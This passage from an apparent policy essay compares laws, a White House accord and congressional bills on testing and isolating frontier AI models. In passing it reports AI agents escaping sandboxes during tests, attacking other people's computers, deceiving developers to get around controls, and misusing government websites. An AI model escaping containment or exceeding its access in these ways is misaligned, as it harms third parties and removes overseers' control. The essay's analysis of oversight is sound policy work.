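| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a public service | Yes, mainly of what the model says | No | Yes, for illegal content |

The EU's law has the clearest duty to test. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the law generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when the worst escapes of 2026 happened.

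A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that follow it assess risks throughout a model's life and send the Commission a safety report before release. The code also comes closer than the Act to calling for isolation. It classes a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, and mentions sandboxes as one defence. This provision wouldn't clearly cover the July attacks, in which the agents attacked other people's computers without copying out their own weights.

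California's SB 53 is unusual because it covers internal use. A large developer's plan must explain how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk. OpenAI says its framework, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, covers models it has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. For internal models, the framework addresses the risk that they get around oversight.

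SB 53 could make a promise of isolation enforceable. If OpenAI wrote into its plan that it would train frontier models offline, it would have to do so, and the state could seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI could change the plan to reconnect them, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which would be more open than the present arrangement. However, a company can avoid the obligation by leaving isolation out of its plan, and $1 million is a small sum for a frontier developer.

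SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count too, but not during a test designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the law to report the July attack to California.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further than either by requiring outside audits of large developers. An auditor could find that a network was poorly isolated, but would have little to enforce if the company had never promised to isolate it.

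China requires companies to test chatbots before release, mostly for illegal or politically unacceptable content. Companies use a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and regulators can refuse to register a chatbot. The rules don't apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China. They show that a government can make every domestic competitor pass a test before launch, but not that it can make them contain an agent during development.

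A company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff would avoid much of the Chinese and European rules. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed doing this.

### Washington's response to the escapes

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board reviews the results. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways, which is close to a promise to contain the models.

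The accord covers nearly all the leading American developers, as a cautious company would want a law to do, but it lacks the force of law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. The White House has at least added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the auditors can publish a failure, the accord may achieve more than the promises of 2023 did.

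The administration's language became firmer after Anthropic revealed that its models had misused government websites. One model had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the response of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, which said that every company must report incidents immediately, repair the damage and put safeguards in place, and that this is "not optional". The Indian news agency IANS calls the statement a directive to secure systems, but the statement specifies no technical standard, such as a closed network, and no penalty. A company that ignored it might face only the White House's anger, though after June that could still be a serious threat.

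The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, could use its legal powers against a company that made false claims about how well it contained its models. It is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. FTC settlements over data security have often required a company to accept outside assessments for 20 years, so a settlement could require isolation without a new law. But it would bind only the company that settled, not its rivals.

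### Bills before Congress

Many members of Congress want compulsory rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast describes two more in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic has written its own draft bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

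| Proposal | Who tests, and when | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, before release | A new regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A new regulator, though with no binding federal safety standards |
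| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency, for 30 to 60 days before release | The government, if the company doesn't follow the agency's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No test; companies must be able to shut their systems down | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | The company and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
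| National AI Charter Act (outline) | The government, in isolated facilities before release | A new federal authority |

Jayapal's outline is the only one of these proposals whose description explicitly mentions isolated testing. It isn't yet a bill, and it also makes much larger demands, including that Congress approve the existence of any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Testing systems in an isolated government facility would also not isolate their training, which would stay on the company's own network.

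The SAFE AI Act deals better with the timing problem, because it would put evaluators in place before staff start using a model. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give companies a reason to isolate their models even if the regulator never ordered it. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

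The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill would probably not cover much of the attack that inspired it. An incident is reportable only if it happens outside "structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

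Under Anthropic's threshold, a model can be blocked only if the danger is foreseeable, near-term and likely to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed did that much harm. A threshold this high protects companies from arbitrary orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline. But it also leaves the smaller break-ins to reporting rules and outside evaluators, although those break-ins are the best warning a regulator is likely to get.

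The bills also differ on state laws. A Senate draft from September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its rule on internal use.

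Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That isn't enough to pass most bills on their own, which takes 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, or to override a veto by Trump, which would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that lawmakers still haven't settled on the core ideas for a final law.

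### The case against compulsory rules

The most common objection is delay. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that compulsory tests before release would slow American developers and help their foreign competitors. If open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, a 30-day review would use up a quarter of that lead, and the 90-day review in the earlier draft of Trump's order would have used up three quarters. Trump postponed signing the order in May because he worried about competition with China.

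Competition is a serious argument against long reviews, but a much weaker one against closed networks. A company can train and test offline while continuing its work, and its American rivals would face the same requirement. An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so American ones would still be at some disadvantage, but it would protect people from American models, which caused the most serious known break-ins of 2026.

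Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, warns that large companies may use safety arguments to win rules that work as a "moat" against smaller competitors. Anthropic's draft is open to this suspicion because Anthropic wrote it, but it would apply only to very large developers, including Anthropic. A rule limited to frontier training and to tests of models that are strong at hacking would not affect most small companies. It would still need to cover outside testing firms of any size, because Anthropic's first disclosed break-ins began in environments that one such firm had built.

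I think the strongest of these objections is that rules go out of date, especially rules about software barriers. A law in early 2026 might have required a sandbox that blocked all but a few approved connections. OpenAI had roughly that kind of sandbox in July, and its agents got out. Even a good technical standard could be obsolete before it took effect, particularly if companies had 18 months to prepare.

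A law can avoid some of this by specifying the result and leaving the method to the company. According to IANS, OpenAI already requires that its limits on what an agent can reach hold even when the agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. A regulator could adopt that standard and have independent teams attack each network with the strongest models available. They would repeat the attack whenever a much stronger model was placed on the network, so the test would get harder without a change to the rule.

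A rule requiring isolation and testing needs inspectors as skilled as the companies' staff, with comparable models and computing power. CAISI and the UK institute have some of that expertise but no right of entry. Giving them that right would burden OpenAI and Anthropic fairly little, since both have already taken much of this work offline and agreed to let some outsiders in. Google, Meta and xAI would have to show that their networks can contain a model that tries to escape.
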